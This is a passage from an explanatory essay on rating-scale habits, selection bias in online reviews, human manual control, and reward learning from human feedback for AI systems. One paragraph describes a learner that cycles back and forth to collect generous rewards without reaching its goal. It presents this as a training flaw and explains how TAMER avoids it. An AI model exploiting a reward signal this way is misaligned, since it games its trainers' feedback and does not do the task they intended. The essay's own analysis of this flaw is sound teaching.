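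Groups also differ in how they use scales. *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* cites research by Lamm and Keller in which people from more interdependent cultures, where the group counts for more, gave more extreme answers than people from more individualistic ones. A company that compares satisfaction with its agent in two countries could therefore be measuring differences in how people use the scale rather than in how satisfied they are. But demographics explained only a small part of the stable differences in the one-year study, so a person's earlier answers are probably a better guide to how she uses a scale than her background is. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Extreme Is It Anyways?* that there has been no clear estimate of how often extreme responding occurs across different scales and populations.

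Henninger and colleagues tested whether people who give extreme answers feel things more strongly. They had 1,398 people play a game of chance. In each of 140 rounds, a player opened one of four doors, won or lost up to 50 pence and rated how positive or negative they felt. The researchers had fixed the amounts in advance and varied only their order, and they estimated each player's extreme responding from separate questions about the experiment. Extreme responders' ratings varied considerably more than other people's, but wins and losses did not move their ratings any more.

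This result counts against the idea that extreme responders have stronger feelings, but it also doesn't quite fit the idea that they rate every feeling more extremely. If they did, a win would also have shifted their ratings more. Much of their extra variation apparently had little to do with what had just happened in the game, so it would be noise to a system that treats ratings as reactions to events.

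### Two raters and a misleading average

Suppose that two raters, Mira and Jonas, score four answers from an AI model on a scale from 1 to 7. Mira stays near the middle and Jonas likes the ends. The usual correction, per-person standardising, replaces each score x with

z = (x − m) / s

where m is the mean of that person's scores and s is their standard deviation. The result is the number of standard deviations by which an answer lies above or below that rater's own average.

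| Answer | Mira | Jonas | Average | Mira's z | Jonas's z | Average z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.41 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 0.00 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.48 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | −1.41 | −0.96 | −1.19 |

The plain average puts B first because Mira prefers A by one point and Jonas prefers B by two. But one point is half the range Mira uses, while two points are a third of the range Jonas uses. Standardising adjusts for this difference and puts A first.

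The correction assumes that the two raters' opinions have the same average and spread. If Jonas sees larger differences between the answers than Mira does, or if the raters scored different answers and his were worse, the correction removes a real difference. The assumption is safer if everyone scores a few of the same cases. With only four scores from each rater, m and s are rough estimates anyway.

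Standardising also can't restore distinctions that a rater never recorded. Jonas gave both C and D a 1, so no formula applied to those scores can show which he thought was worse. If a rater gives everything a 7, s is zero and the formula has no result. Standardising shifts and stretches a person's whole scale evenly, but the tanh formula distorts scores most near the ends.

More elaborate corrections estimate the style separately. Henninger and colleagues used an IRTree, a statistical model that treats an answer on a seven-point scale as up to three decisions. The person first decides whether to choose the middle. If they don't, they pick a side, then decide whether to choose the endpoint on that side or a less extreme point. The model estimates extreme responding from this last decision across a set of separate questions. Such estimates depend on which model is used. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra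 and colleagues compared an IRTree with another common model in *Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (2023) and found that the two differ substantially in what they treat as extreme responding.

All of these methods need several answers from each person. If a user sets one autonomy slider once, she has given no other answers to standardise that setting against. A short description of what the agent will do at each position would help her more than any later correction.

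### Who bothers to give stars

Researchers in these experiments asked everyone for an answer, whereas online star ratings come only from people who choose to give them. Those ratings typically follow a J-shaped distribution, with many fives, a smaller group of ones and few ratings in between. Selection can produce this shape even when raters are honest and moderate, so it isn't necessarily a sign of extreme responding.

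In an invented example, 100 people buy a kettle, and each would give it between one and five stars. Those with strong opinions are more likely to post a rating.

| Stars | Buyers with this opinion | Share who post it | Ratings posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 50% | 10 |

Three stars is the most common opinion, but the posted ratings form a J-shaped distribution. The average posted rating is 3.6 stars, compared with an average opinion of 3.2, even though nobody has exaggerated their opinion.

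Researchers test whether selection has this effect in practice by comparing volunteers with people who all have to answer. Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (*Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, 2009) had a group of students rate a music CD whose Amazon ratings had a J-shaped distribution. The students' ratings clustered around the middle. Hu and colleagues identified two kinds of selection. People mostly buy what they expect to like, and buyers with moderate opinions often don't bother to review. The experiment removed both at once, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

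Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, compared the ratings that users of Yahoo's music service gave to songs they chose with ratings of songs picked at random. Low ratings were much more common for the random songs. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The Polarity of Online Reviews*, analysed more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and used experiments and surveys to confirm that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review. Ratings were more polarised on platforms where customers were more selective about what they reviewed.

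Selection is a well-supported cause of the J, but people's use of the scale probably adds to it. Brucks, in the Stanford University article, says that consumers tend to give five stars by default and that a difference of 0.2 points can get a rideshare driver removed from the platform. A passenger who knows this has a reason to give five stars to an ordinary ride, and those fives would remain even if every passenger had to answer. Standardising each passenger's scores would not make up for the passengers who don't rate, because it works only on ratings that exist. Developers who train models on voluntary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings face the same problem.

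### From stars to thumbs

YouTube reported in a 2009 blog post, *Five Stars Dominate Ratings*, that nearly all ratings on the site were fives, with ones a distant second. The company concluded that viewers rated a video when they loved it and otherwise mostly did nothing, so the stars worked as a seal of approval. In 2010 it replaced them with thumbs up and thumbs down. If viewers were already using the stars this way, the change lost little information from the typical rating, though it did lose the threes and fours that a minority had chosen with care.

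Netflix gave different reasons when it made the same change, from stars to thumbs, in 2017. Its stars predicted how much each viewer would like a film, but many viewers thought they were an average of other people's ratings, as on a shopping site. Todd Yellin, then a vice-president at the company, added that people might give a documentary five stars and a silly film three, but watch the silly film more often. The stars recorded viewers' opinions of a film's quality, but Netflix wanted to know what to recommend next. In its tests, thumbs brought in 200% more ratings than stars.

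Three times as many ratings can make up for a coarser scale. The posted ratings in the kettle example have an entropy of 2.1 bits each. Converting fours and fives to thumbs up and the rest to thumbs down reduces this to 0.97 bits each, but three thumbs together could carry up to 2.9 bits. The additional thumbs help only if they come from considered opinions. Netflix's figure shows that people rated more, but not that the recommendations improved. The company had also changed the question from how good a film was to whether the viewer wanted more like it, so the number of positions may not explain the whole increase.

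A like-or-dislike scale doesn't record whether someone liked a film or loved it, and collecting more ratings cannot recover that difference for an individual viewer. In 2022, Netflix acknowledged that viewers' feelings could go beyond a simple like or dislike, and it added a double thumbs up for favourites. Its scale now has three positions, two of them positive.

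## Steering and stopping a machine by hand

A person steering a machine sees the effect of each input almost at once and can correct it with the next, so a series of crude inputs may still produce a precise result. This feedback is rare when someone gives a film a thumbs up. Researchers have studied manual control since the 1940s, mostly with joysticks, and some operators in these studies pushed a graded control all the way to one end and then to the other.

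### Proportional and bang-bang control

Under proportional control, the operator pushes harder when the error is larger:

push = K × error

where K sets how strongly she responds. Under bang-bang control, she pushes as hard as she can one way and then as hard as she can the other way.

Bang-bang control can be faster than proportional control, though it sounds cruder. Suppose someone has to move a heavy trolley 4 metres across smooth ice and stop it on a line, and can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. With bang-bang control, she pushes at full force for 2 seconds to get the trolley halfway, then pulls at full force for 2 seconds to stop it on the line. If she instead starts at full force and keeps the force proportional to the remaining distance, the trolley reaches the line after 3.1 seconds but is still moving at 2 metres per second. It overshoots by 4 metres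 and, without friction, would swing back and forth forever. She can prevent this by also adjusting the force for the trolley's speed, but the trolley then takes more than 4 seconds to come to rest.

Bushaw showed in 1953 that bang-bang control is faster in cases like this, and other researchers extended the result to linear systems in general (reviewed in Gaines, 1969, *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*). A person who uses only the ends of a joystick's range may therefore be steering very well.

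### Pilots at the ends of the stick

Gaines's review describes a 1963 experiment in which Hall asked highly skilled pilots to control a simulated aircraft. The pilots used a stick to keep an error on a display small despite a random disturbance. Hall varied how quickly the aircraft responded and how fast its oscillations died away (its damping).

When the aircraft responded quickly and was well damped, the pilots moved the stick smoothly. Their steering fit a linear model well, in which the pilot's response is proportional to the error and its rate of change, after a delay of 0.2 seconds. When the aircraft was slow and poorly damped, they added what Hall called "rather frantic switching" between the two ends of the stick's range. The pilots rated the handling as good in the conditions where they steered smoothly.

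The switching depended on the aircraft, so a general preference for extreme inputs can't explain it. It also came at irregular intervals and had no clear connection with the moments when the error changed sign, so it wasn't strict bang-bang control. Diamantides, who had reported a similar effect in 1958, thought that pilots were moving the stick sharply to find out how the aircraft would respond. Less skilled pilots did this more, and in at least one pilot it faded with practice.

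Gaines's own records show a similar change within a single session. An operator followed a slow wave with a joystick while the machine's lag increased. His hand traced the wave in small steps when the lag was about a quarter of a second, but the steps had become large, rapid swings by the time it reached about 0.7 seconds. The two recordings were only seconds apart, and Gaines thought it plausible that the operator hadn't changed his strategy. He had already argued in a talk at Cambridge, *Discontinuities in Tracking Strategies* (Gaines, 1965), that people always steer in separate corrections, and that a lag spaces these corrections out enough for an observer to see them.

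Gaines also found something like bang-bang control inside each movement of the hand. If a person pushes with constant force for half of a movement and brakes with the same force for the other half, the hand's speed rises and falls in a triangle, and

distance = ½ × peak speed × duration

His measurements fitted this rule better than a proportional one, which would have given every movement the same duration. The movements still varied in length. Even if the force within a movement has only two directions, the person can move the stick to many positions by varying the force's strength and duration.

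If operators mainly use the ends of a joystick, a switch might serve them just as well, depending on how the control affects the machine. In a zero-order system, the joystick's position sets the machine's position. In a first-order system it sets the speed, and in a second-order system the acceleration, as with the trolley. Pew found in 1963 that people controlled a second-order system about as well with a two-position switch as with a joystick. Young and Meiry found that people tracked better with the switch. Kilpatrick found no significant difference on some systems, but on a very difficult one the joystick's typical error was 50% higher than the switch's.

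Young and Meiry's explanation is that an operator has to keep track of the total effect of her past inputs. With a joystick, she must add up a constantly varying push. With a switch, she adds up only the time spent on each side. If the control gives identical pulses, she can count how many more went one way than the other. Gaines reported that pulse controls improved performance on high-order systems and tired people less. The advantage depends on the machine being sluggish enough to smooth out the pulses.

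### Steering by taps

In 1947 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people steer by intermittent control, making separate corrections with pauses between them, even when their movements look smooth. Loram, Lakie and colleagues (2010) tested whether such control is good enough for a demanding task in *Human control of an inverted pendulum*. They asked 11 healthy adults to balance a virtual inverted pendulum, a weight above its pivot that falls unless something keeps correcting it, like a broom standing on a palm. The pendulum was about as unstable as a standing person.

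Participants saw the pendulum as a dot on a screen and controlled it with a sensitive joystick. They either held the joystick throughout or tapped it gently, leaving the pendulum uncontrolled between taps. Each trial lasted 200 seconds and included unpredictable disturbances. Depending on the trial, participants tried to keep the dot in the centre, to keep it still anywhere on the screen, or to intervene as late as they could without losing it.

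When participants tried to keep the dot in the centre, it strayed by an average of 2.4 mm with tapping and 3.3 mm with continuous contact. In the trials where they tried to keep it centred or still, it also moved more slowly with tapping, at 4.4 mm per second compared with 5.5. The most common rate was two taps per second, but this fell to 0.6 when participants had to wait as long as they could. How often people intervene therefore depends a good deal on their instructions, even with the same machine.

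In the full paper, published under the same title in 2011, Loram, Gollee and colleagues described the advantage of tapping as slight. Tapping also shortened the delay before people responded and worked better when the joystick's sensitivity changed. With both methods, people's movements had no significant relation to disturbances faster than one or two cycles per second, so keeping hold of the joystick did not let them deal with faster disturbances.

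### The delay before a second correction

A more direct test is to require two corrections in quick succession. Van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues (2013), in *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*, asked 13 people aged 22 to 34 to follow a dot that jumped left or right without warning, then jumped again 0.05 to 4 seconds later. If people control continuously, they should respond to the second jump as quickly as to the first. If they have to finish planning one response before planning another, they should respond more slowly to a second jump that comes soon after the first.

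The second response was slower when the jumps were close together and in opposite directions:

| What the joystick set | Delay after first jump | Second response slower at gaps up to | Largest extra delay (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 176 ms | 250 ms | 157 ms |
| Speed | 230 ms | 350 ms | 204 ms |
| Acceleration, without a tendency to fall | 287 ms | 550 ms | 256 ms |
| Acceleration, with a tendency to fall | 272 ms | 550 ms | 263 ms |

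The refractory period is the time during which one response delays the next. It grew as the joystick's effect became more indirect, but making the system unstable did not change it. Van de Kamp and colleagues suggest that the brain needs this time to choose and plan a response, and that planning takes longer when the operator must account for speed as well as position.

With the joysticks that set speed or acceleration, there was no measurable extra delay when the second jump went the same way as the first, so people do not pause for half a second after every correction. Adding to a movement may need less new planning than reversing it. The delays that did occur were not just a habit that people could drop when asked, because the researchers had designed the set-up and instructions to make control as continuous as possible.

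Other evidence for intermittent control is less decisive. In Lakie and Loram's *Manually controlled human balancing using visual, vestibular and proprioceptive senses* (2006), ten people balanced either themselves or an equivalent pendulum by hand, and made small adjustments about every 400 milliseconds. But Loram, van de Kamp and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Motor System Need Intermittent Control?*, concede that a continuous model with the right settings and some added noise can reproduce most of the earlier findings. They give more weight to the refractory period, because continuous control does not produce or explain it. Morasso (2011), in *'Brute force' vs. 'gentle taps' in the control of unstable loads*, found the evidence from tapping convincing too. The experiments with jumping dots deliberately left out the sense of balance and the body's sense of its own position, which feed faster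 reflexes, so they are evidence about steering by eye. The wider claim that all human movement is fundamentally intermittent remains controversial.

### How separate corrections add up

Intermittent steering can be finely graded because the machine adds up the corrections. If the joystick sets a crane's speed, the crane's change of position is

Σ (speed × duration)

summed over all the taps. The operator can vary the strength of a tap, its length and the time before the next one. Even if every tap moved the crane exactly 1 cm to the left or right, ten taps could leave it in any of 11 positions.

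Seeing the result between taps helps even more. Suppose the crane is 10 cm from its target and the operator misjudges every correction by 20%. After one correction it is still 2 cm away, after two 0.4 cm, and after three less than 1 mm. At two corrections per second, the three take a second and a half. If she had to choose one fixed setting in advance, the same 20% misjudgement would leave the crane 2 cm off.

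Intermittent control can still produce smooth movement. Loram and colleagues define it by when new information affects the plan. Between those moments, the hand can follow a smooth, already planned movement, which is why recordings of intermittent control can look continuous. In their model, a new correction starts only after a minimum interval has passed and the situation has drifted far enough from what the person predicted. *State-space intermittent feedback stabilization of a dual balancing task* also favours a threshold over corrections at regular intervals, on the grounds that fixed timing could hardly adapt to different balancing tasks.

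### Holding a level of pressure

Pen pressure is harder to control than a slider's position because the user cannot see it directly. *Pressure Widgets* (Ramos, Boulos and Balakrishnan, 2004) tested 12 people with little or no experience of pressure-sensitive devices. They used a tablet that could register 1,024 levels of pressure, and pressing harder moved a cursor along a line. The study divided the line into 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 targets. Participants had to move the cursor to the highlighted target and confirm it, for example by holding the pressure steady for a second or quickly lifting the pen.

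With the cursor visible, people could reliably use about six levels of pressure, although the control had 1,024 positions. Up to six levels, error rates were between 1% and 8% for every confirmation method except a sideways stroke of the pen, which disturbed the pressure. Performance was much worse with more levels.

When the cursor disappeared as soon as they pressed, people managed about four levels, with errors of about 5% for two of the methods and 15% for the other two, including the quick lift. The target still changed colour when participants reached it, and they often searched for the right pressure by going back and forth. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many levels people could produce from touch and memory alone, though the number is probably lower. Participants had first practised for an hour with the visible cursor, and Ramos and colleagues leave open whether much more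 practice would let people do as well without it. Later tests with pens and styluses also found that people hold pressure levels poorly without additional feedback.

Six levels correspond to 2.6 bits, the same as Miller's average for judging a single quantity. The match is probably a coincidence, because Miller's participants had to name a level from memory, while people using the pen could watch the cursor and correct it. Light pressure was the hardest to control, so a designer could make better use of the same pen by giving the light end of the range fewer, wider levels.

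### Two sliders and a moving target

With several inputs, the operator also has to work out which input caused which effect. Xiao and Bramley, in *The Benefits of Staying Local* (2026), gave people two sliders, A and B, each running from 0 to 300, which together determined a third quantity, C. Participants had to bring C into a target region that kept moving. At each step, they set the sliders, pressed a key and saw the new value of C. Each of six rounds had 40 steps and a different hidden rule, which added or multiplied linear, exponential or quadratic effects of the sliders. The researchers recruited 36 people and excluded four, two of whom had left both sliders untouched for a whole round.

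The others hit the target between 9 times out of 40, with multiplied quadratic effects, and 23 times out of 40, with added linear ones. They did better than random choices under every rule. Xiao and Bramley suggest that people can do this without knowing the whole rule, by assuming that the last change they saw will continue in a straight line:

change in slider = desired change in C ÷ effect on C per unit of slider

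If raising A by 20 has just raised C by 40, C rises by 2 for each unit of A, so someone who wants C to rise by another 30 raises A by 15. This works for small moves under most rules. It fails with a quadratic rule once the slider passes the turning point and the effect changes direction. The rules that were easy or hard for participants were also easy or hard for a simulated controller that used this method.

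Participants seem to have preferred moving one slider at a time. A model that penalised moving both sliders described their choices best. Adding a penalty for moving the sliders far did not improve it, possibly because people moved further than necessary to land safely in the middle of the target. All the participants also passed the researchers' test for preferring to move one slider, but this is weaker evidence because the test was easy to pass. Only 0.66% of all possible settings involve moving exactly one slider, so someone who did this in a few steps out of a hundred would count as preferring it.

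These results are evidence against the idea that people naturally push every graded control to its ends, since participants who did that would have missed most of the targets. But the evidence is indirect, because Xiao and Bramley do not report how often people used the ends of the sliders. Moving one input at a time also makes mistakes easier to trace. A user who gives her agent more autonomy and a new set of tools on the same day won't know which change caused the mistakes that follow.

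### Emergencies

A person steering a machine has time for a second correction, but in an emergency they may have time for only one response. They can respond too strongly or too weakly, and engineers have designed controls for both errors.

A technician who programs an industrial robot often stands within reach of its arm, holding a portable control called a teach pendant. The international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, requires the pendant to have a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position. If she lets go, perhaps because she has fainted or dropped the pendant, the robot stops. It also stops if she squeezes the switch hard, as a frightened person may do. She then has to release the switch completely before she can start the robot again, so that relaxing her hand through the middle position does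 not set it moving.

The switch has three positions but only two commands, run and stop. The middle position runs the machine and both extremes stop it, so the designer doesn't have to predict whether a person will let go or squeeze harder in a panic. On an ordinary throttle, where more pressure means more speed, squeezing harder would make the accident worse.

Mercedes-Benz introduced brake assist in 1996, after tests in a driving simulator had shown that many drivers in an emergency hit the brake pedal quickly but did not press it hard enough. The pedal is a graded control, and these drivers used only part of its range when they needed all of it. Brake assist measures how fast the pedal goes down and, if it moves much faster than in normal braking, applies full braking force until the driver eases off. As with the quick swipes that Brucks and Levav saw on sliders, the speed of a movement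 can reveal an intention that its final position does not. The designer has to choose the speed threshold carefully, because a car that brakes fully when the driver wanted only to slow down may be hit from behind.

Automation that sometimes stops the machine by itself can make people slower to stop it. Psychologists usually measure how quickly people stop an action when they alone are responsible for stopping it. In *Shared control impairs cognitive control*, Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025) instead had people share control with an AI that often, but not always, stopped the action, as in a partially automated car. People were significantly slower to stop, even when the AI did not intervene. At 108 km/h, a car travels another 3 metres for every tenth of a second of delay.

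Slower human stopping does not necessarily make the combination less safe. If the AI stops the machine in a share a of emergencies, and the person fails in a share h of those it leaves to her, the share that nobody stops is

(1 − a) × h

Suppose a person working alone fails to stop in time in 5% of emergencies. If an AI catches 90% of emergencies, her failure rate on the rest could double to 10% and only 1% of all emergencies would go wrong. But the AI might miss the cases that are also hardest for her, and her failure rate could then rise much further. Bissett and colleagues conclude that designers should weigh the benefits of partial automation against how much it impairs human control. To do this, designers would have to measure how people respond to the cases the automation misses, since testing them without the automation would overestimate how quickly they respond when using it.

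### From joysticks to software agents

The arithmetic of repeated corrections also applies to software, provided the user can see what each correction did. If a writing assistant shows a new draft a few seconds after she asks for something shorter, she can reach the length she wants in two or three rough requests, so she has little need for a length slider with a hundred positions. An agent that works through the night gives her much slower feedback. She may tighten its limits after one bad result, tighten them again before the first change has taken effect, and end up with an agent that asks her about everything. Hall's pilots struggled in a similar way with aircraft that responded slowly, although these experiments did not test whether supervisors of agents react like pilots.

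A joystick error is also easier to undo. If a crane goes too far left, a tap to the right brings it back, but if an agent emails the wrong client, a second email can't undo the first. For actions like this, whether the agent waits before acting matters more than how accurate later corrections are.

The half-second limits of manual control have little bearing on someone who reads an agent's plan for two minutes before answering, but they matter when an agent carries out dozens of actions in a second, because the others are complete by the time a person has responded to one. The tasks also differ. The participants with joysticks watched a dot for 200 seconds and could see the error as a distance on the screen, while a supervisor has to read what the agent has done and decide whether anything is wrong, often while doing something else. Data on how often users interrupt coding agents are therefore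 a better guide to supervisors' behaviour than tapping rates.

The enabling switch is a more useful model than brake assist, because the machine stops when the person does nothing. An agent built on the same principle would treat an unanswered permission prompt as a refusal. Brake assist is harder to copy because frantic clicking could mean that the user wants the agent to stop or to hurry up, which is one reason to give her a separate stop control. Even with that control, stopping at once isn't always safe. A robot arm that halts usually does no further harm, but an agent that halts while moving a company's records may leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one.

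## Teaching an AI system with ratings, sliders and thumbs

Unlike a crane operator, who can correct the crane each time it strays, someone training an AI system wants her feedback to carry over to cases she will never see. Software therefore has to infer her general preferences from that feedback. Developers often build a reward model to do this, a program that gives higher scores to answers or actions that people are likely to prefer. They then train the AI system to score well. If the reward model infers the wrong preferences, the mistake can affect everything the system does.

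### From choices to rewards

In the most common format, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, relates her choice to the rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Here r is the reward. If two answers have the same reward, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A is ahead by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is ahead by 3, 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices more probable, by reducing

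loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

for every pair. When the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69 and training pushes them apart. Once the chosen answer is 3 ahead, the loss is only 0.05 and the pair has little further effect. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), applies the same formula to the language model itself, without a separate reward model.

Binary choices can reveal degrees of preference if enough people judge the same pair. If 73% of them choose A, the formula puts A ahead by 1. But developers usually collect only one or a few judgements per pair, so the reward model has to infer most of the strength from patterns across different pairs. Percentages also can't separate the strength of a preference from the noise in people's judgements. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) notes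 that multiplying all the reward gaps for a request and the noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains that the size of a reward gap matters most when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky one that earns 1 nine times out of ten and ends badly otherwise. If the bad outcome is worth −5, the risky action averages 0.4 and is the better choice. If it is worth −20, the risky action averages −1.1 and the safe one is better. People would rank the three outcomes in the same order either way, so the agent can't work out which action to take from their rankings alone. Knowing the strength of a preference also helps with pairs that nobody has compared. If A is much better than C but only slightly better than B, then B is better than C.

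### Scale feedback

The simplest way to learn how strongly people prefer something is to ask them. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two videos of a robot bringing a drink to a customer. People used a slider to indicate which behaviour was better and by how much. The robot's reward for each path was a weighted sum of features such as speed, height and the drink it carried, and the robot had to learn the weights.

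A simplified case shows why a slider could teach it faster. Suppose path P is 2 units faster and 1 unit higher than path Q. If the person chooses P, the robot learns only that

2 × (weight of speed) + 1 × (weight of height) > 0

which rules out half of the possible weights. A noiseless slider answer gives the actual value of the sum, up to the person's own scale, and leaves far fewer possibilities.

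To allow for that scale, Wilde and colleagues assumed that people place the slider according to

slider = reward gap / (α × largest possible gap)

with anything beyond −1 or 1 recorded as −1 or 1. The largest possible gap is the one between the best and worst paths in that person's eyes. The saturation parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this gap at which she already moves the slider to the end.

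Suppose one path is better than another by 0.4 of the largest gap. A person with α = 1 puts the slider at 0.4. A person with α = 0.25 puts it at the end, as she would for any gap of 0.25 or more. Their preferences are equally strong, and her answer is more extreme only because she uses the slider differently. This is a form of the extreme response style seen on other rating scales. If she puts the slider at 0.4, her preference is only 0.1 of the largest gap.

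The robot estimated α together with the weights, based on how consistent a person's answers to different pairs were. It took an answer at the end of the slider to mean that the gap was at least that large. This makes better use of extreme answers than taking them literally, but it requires several answers from the same person.

### How much noise the slider carries

Real people don't follow the formula exactly, so Wilde and colleagues added normally distributed noise to its output and rounded the result to the nearest slider position. Their slider moved in steps of 0.1, which gave it 21 positions. With steps of 1, it would have had three, equivalent to "A", "B" and "About Equal".

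The user studies set the noise at a standard deviation of 0.35. The slider is 2 units long, so its 21 positions span only about six standard deviations (2 / 0.35 = 5.7). If the same person judged the same pair twice, her two answers would typically differ by 0.35 × √2, or about five positions. Reducing the slider to seven positions would therefore raise the typical error only from 0.35 to about 0.36.

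The figure of 0.35 is rough, however. It came from a pilot with three people, in which Wilde and colleagues tried 20 values and kept the one that best predicted held-out answers. They didn't ask the same question twice, so the noise estimate also includes any errors in the model. If a participant cared about something that wasn't among the robot's features, her answers would look noisy even if they were perfectly consistent. Wilde and colleagues take the high value as a sign that their model may be inaccurate.

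### Two user studies

Wilde and colleagues first compared the slider with the three-option format in simulations of a self-driving car. With simulated users at a low noise level of 0.1, the slider improved the match between learned and true weights by roughly 0.1 after 20 questions, on a measure whose maximum is 1. At a noise level of 0.3, closer to that of the real participants, the slider still led to more accurate weights but hardly improved predictions of users' answers.

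Two user studies followed, with 18 and 14 participants. Each person answered 10 questions per method, watched the path the robot had learned to prefer, and rated how well it fitted their preferences. They also answered 10 more slider questions as a test. The first study compared the methods using random pairs of paths, while the second used pairs that the software selected as likely to be most informative.

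| | Study 1: three options | Study 1: slider | Study 2: three options | Study 2: slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of test answers | −51.2 | −36.2 | −46.0 | −28.8 |
| Final behaviour, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Ease, out of 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Expressiveness, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The prediction score is the logarithm of the probability that the learned model gave to a person's test answers, so numbers closer to zero are better. The slider's advantage on this score was highly significant in both studies, but the predictions were still poor. If the logarithms are natural, a model that gave all 21 positions equal probability would score about −30, close to the better of the two slider results.

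People found the three-option questions significantly easier. Their ratings of the final behaviour and of expressiveness didn't differ reliably between the formats, though the three-option format scored slightly higher on both in the first study. A robot can find someone's favourite path without being able to predict how she would compare two mediocre ones, and Wilde and colleagues suspect that 10 questions of either kind were enough to find a good path in such a simple task.

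The main test also favoured the slider, because all of its questions were slider questions. Someone who tended to move the slider to its ends would do so in both training and the test, and only the slider-trained model could have learned that habit. To check this, Wilde and colleagues took models trained on seven questions and tested them on three slider questions and three three-option questions. The slider still did better, but its advantage could have come from the three slider questions.

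The three-option answers may have had another disadvantage. The software treated them as a very coarse slider, on which "About Equal" covers every preference less than halfway from the center to either end. If real people choose a side when their preference is weaker than that, the software would have recorded some mild preferences as strong ones. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated users followed the same rule as the software.

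### Rewarding a learner while it acts

In earlier experiments, people rewarded a learner action by action. Each reward was an absolute judgement, which people find harder to make than a side-by-side comparison of two things. In Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal introduced in 2006, people taught a virtual robot to bake a cake. They could set a reward between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down, and could attach it to a particular object.

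Participants couldn't give the robot instructions, but many used rewards as instructions. Some rewarded an empty bowl on a shelf, for example, to suggest that the robot pick it up next. The learning software applied such a reward to the robot's previous action instead. On average, about 70% of a participant's rewards were positive, even though the robot made many mistakes. When Thomaz and Breazeal later added a separate way for people to point at objects, the robot learned faster.

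Generous rewards can teach the wrong behaviour if the software simply maximises their total. Suppose a trainer gives 0.8 for a step towards the goal and −0.3 for a step away from it. A robot that goes back and forth earns 0.5 every two steps and can do so forever, whereas reaching the goal ends the rewards.

TAMER, a 2009 method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, avoids this problem. Trainers pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval, and could press repeatedly for emphasis. The software learned to predict the trainer's response to each possible action, then took the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future rewards. People taught it to play reasonable Tetris within a few games. Because TAMER only compared the predictions for different actions, it didn't matter if a trainer was generous to all of them.

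Rewards also depend on what the trainer has come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog and found that the same behaviour received more positive feedback from people who had seen the dog improve than from people who had seen it get worse. A trainer's rating of 0.5 may therefore mean something different on Friday than it did on Monday, even if she enters exactly the value she intends each time.

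### Strength labels for language models

Raters of language models usually say in words how strongly they prefer an answer. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had raters compare two answers to each request and say whether one was slightly better, better or much better. Raters could reject both answers as invalid, but they couldn't call them equal, because the researchers wanted to stop them from avoiding a choice. Most pairs had three to five raters.

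The raters agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. On this measure, 0 is agreement by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count much more than small ones. The researchers then kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which even these were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs with an average rating near zero raised it to 0.878. But discarding judgements that disagree is bound to increase agreement, so 0.489 is the better guide to how consistently people give strength labels.

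After averaging and rounding, the most common overall preference was 0, with 22% of pairs. Individual raters could not choose 0, so a zero meant that they had disagreed, for instance when two found the first answer slightly better and one found the second slightly better. Anyone who saw only the averages could have mistaken this cluster in the middle for a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale.

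The same people also rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The difference between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference, partly because raters gave the ratings and the preference in one sitting and could keep them consistent. Still, raters preferred one answer overall in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so comparing the answers revealed differences that the five-point scale missed.

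### How training uses strength

Developers have several ways to include strength in the Bradley–Terry loss. In the margin method, the chosen answer has to be ahead by an amount m that grows with the label:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In the scaled method, which Wang and colleagues introduced, m multiplies the ordinary loss instead. Suppose the chosen answer is currently 1 ahead, and m is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". The strength with which training pushes the two rewards further apart is then:

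| Method | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore strength | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Scaled | 0.27 | 0.81 |

Both methods push harder for "much better", but the margin method goes on pushing until the gap is well above 3.

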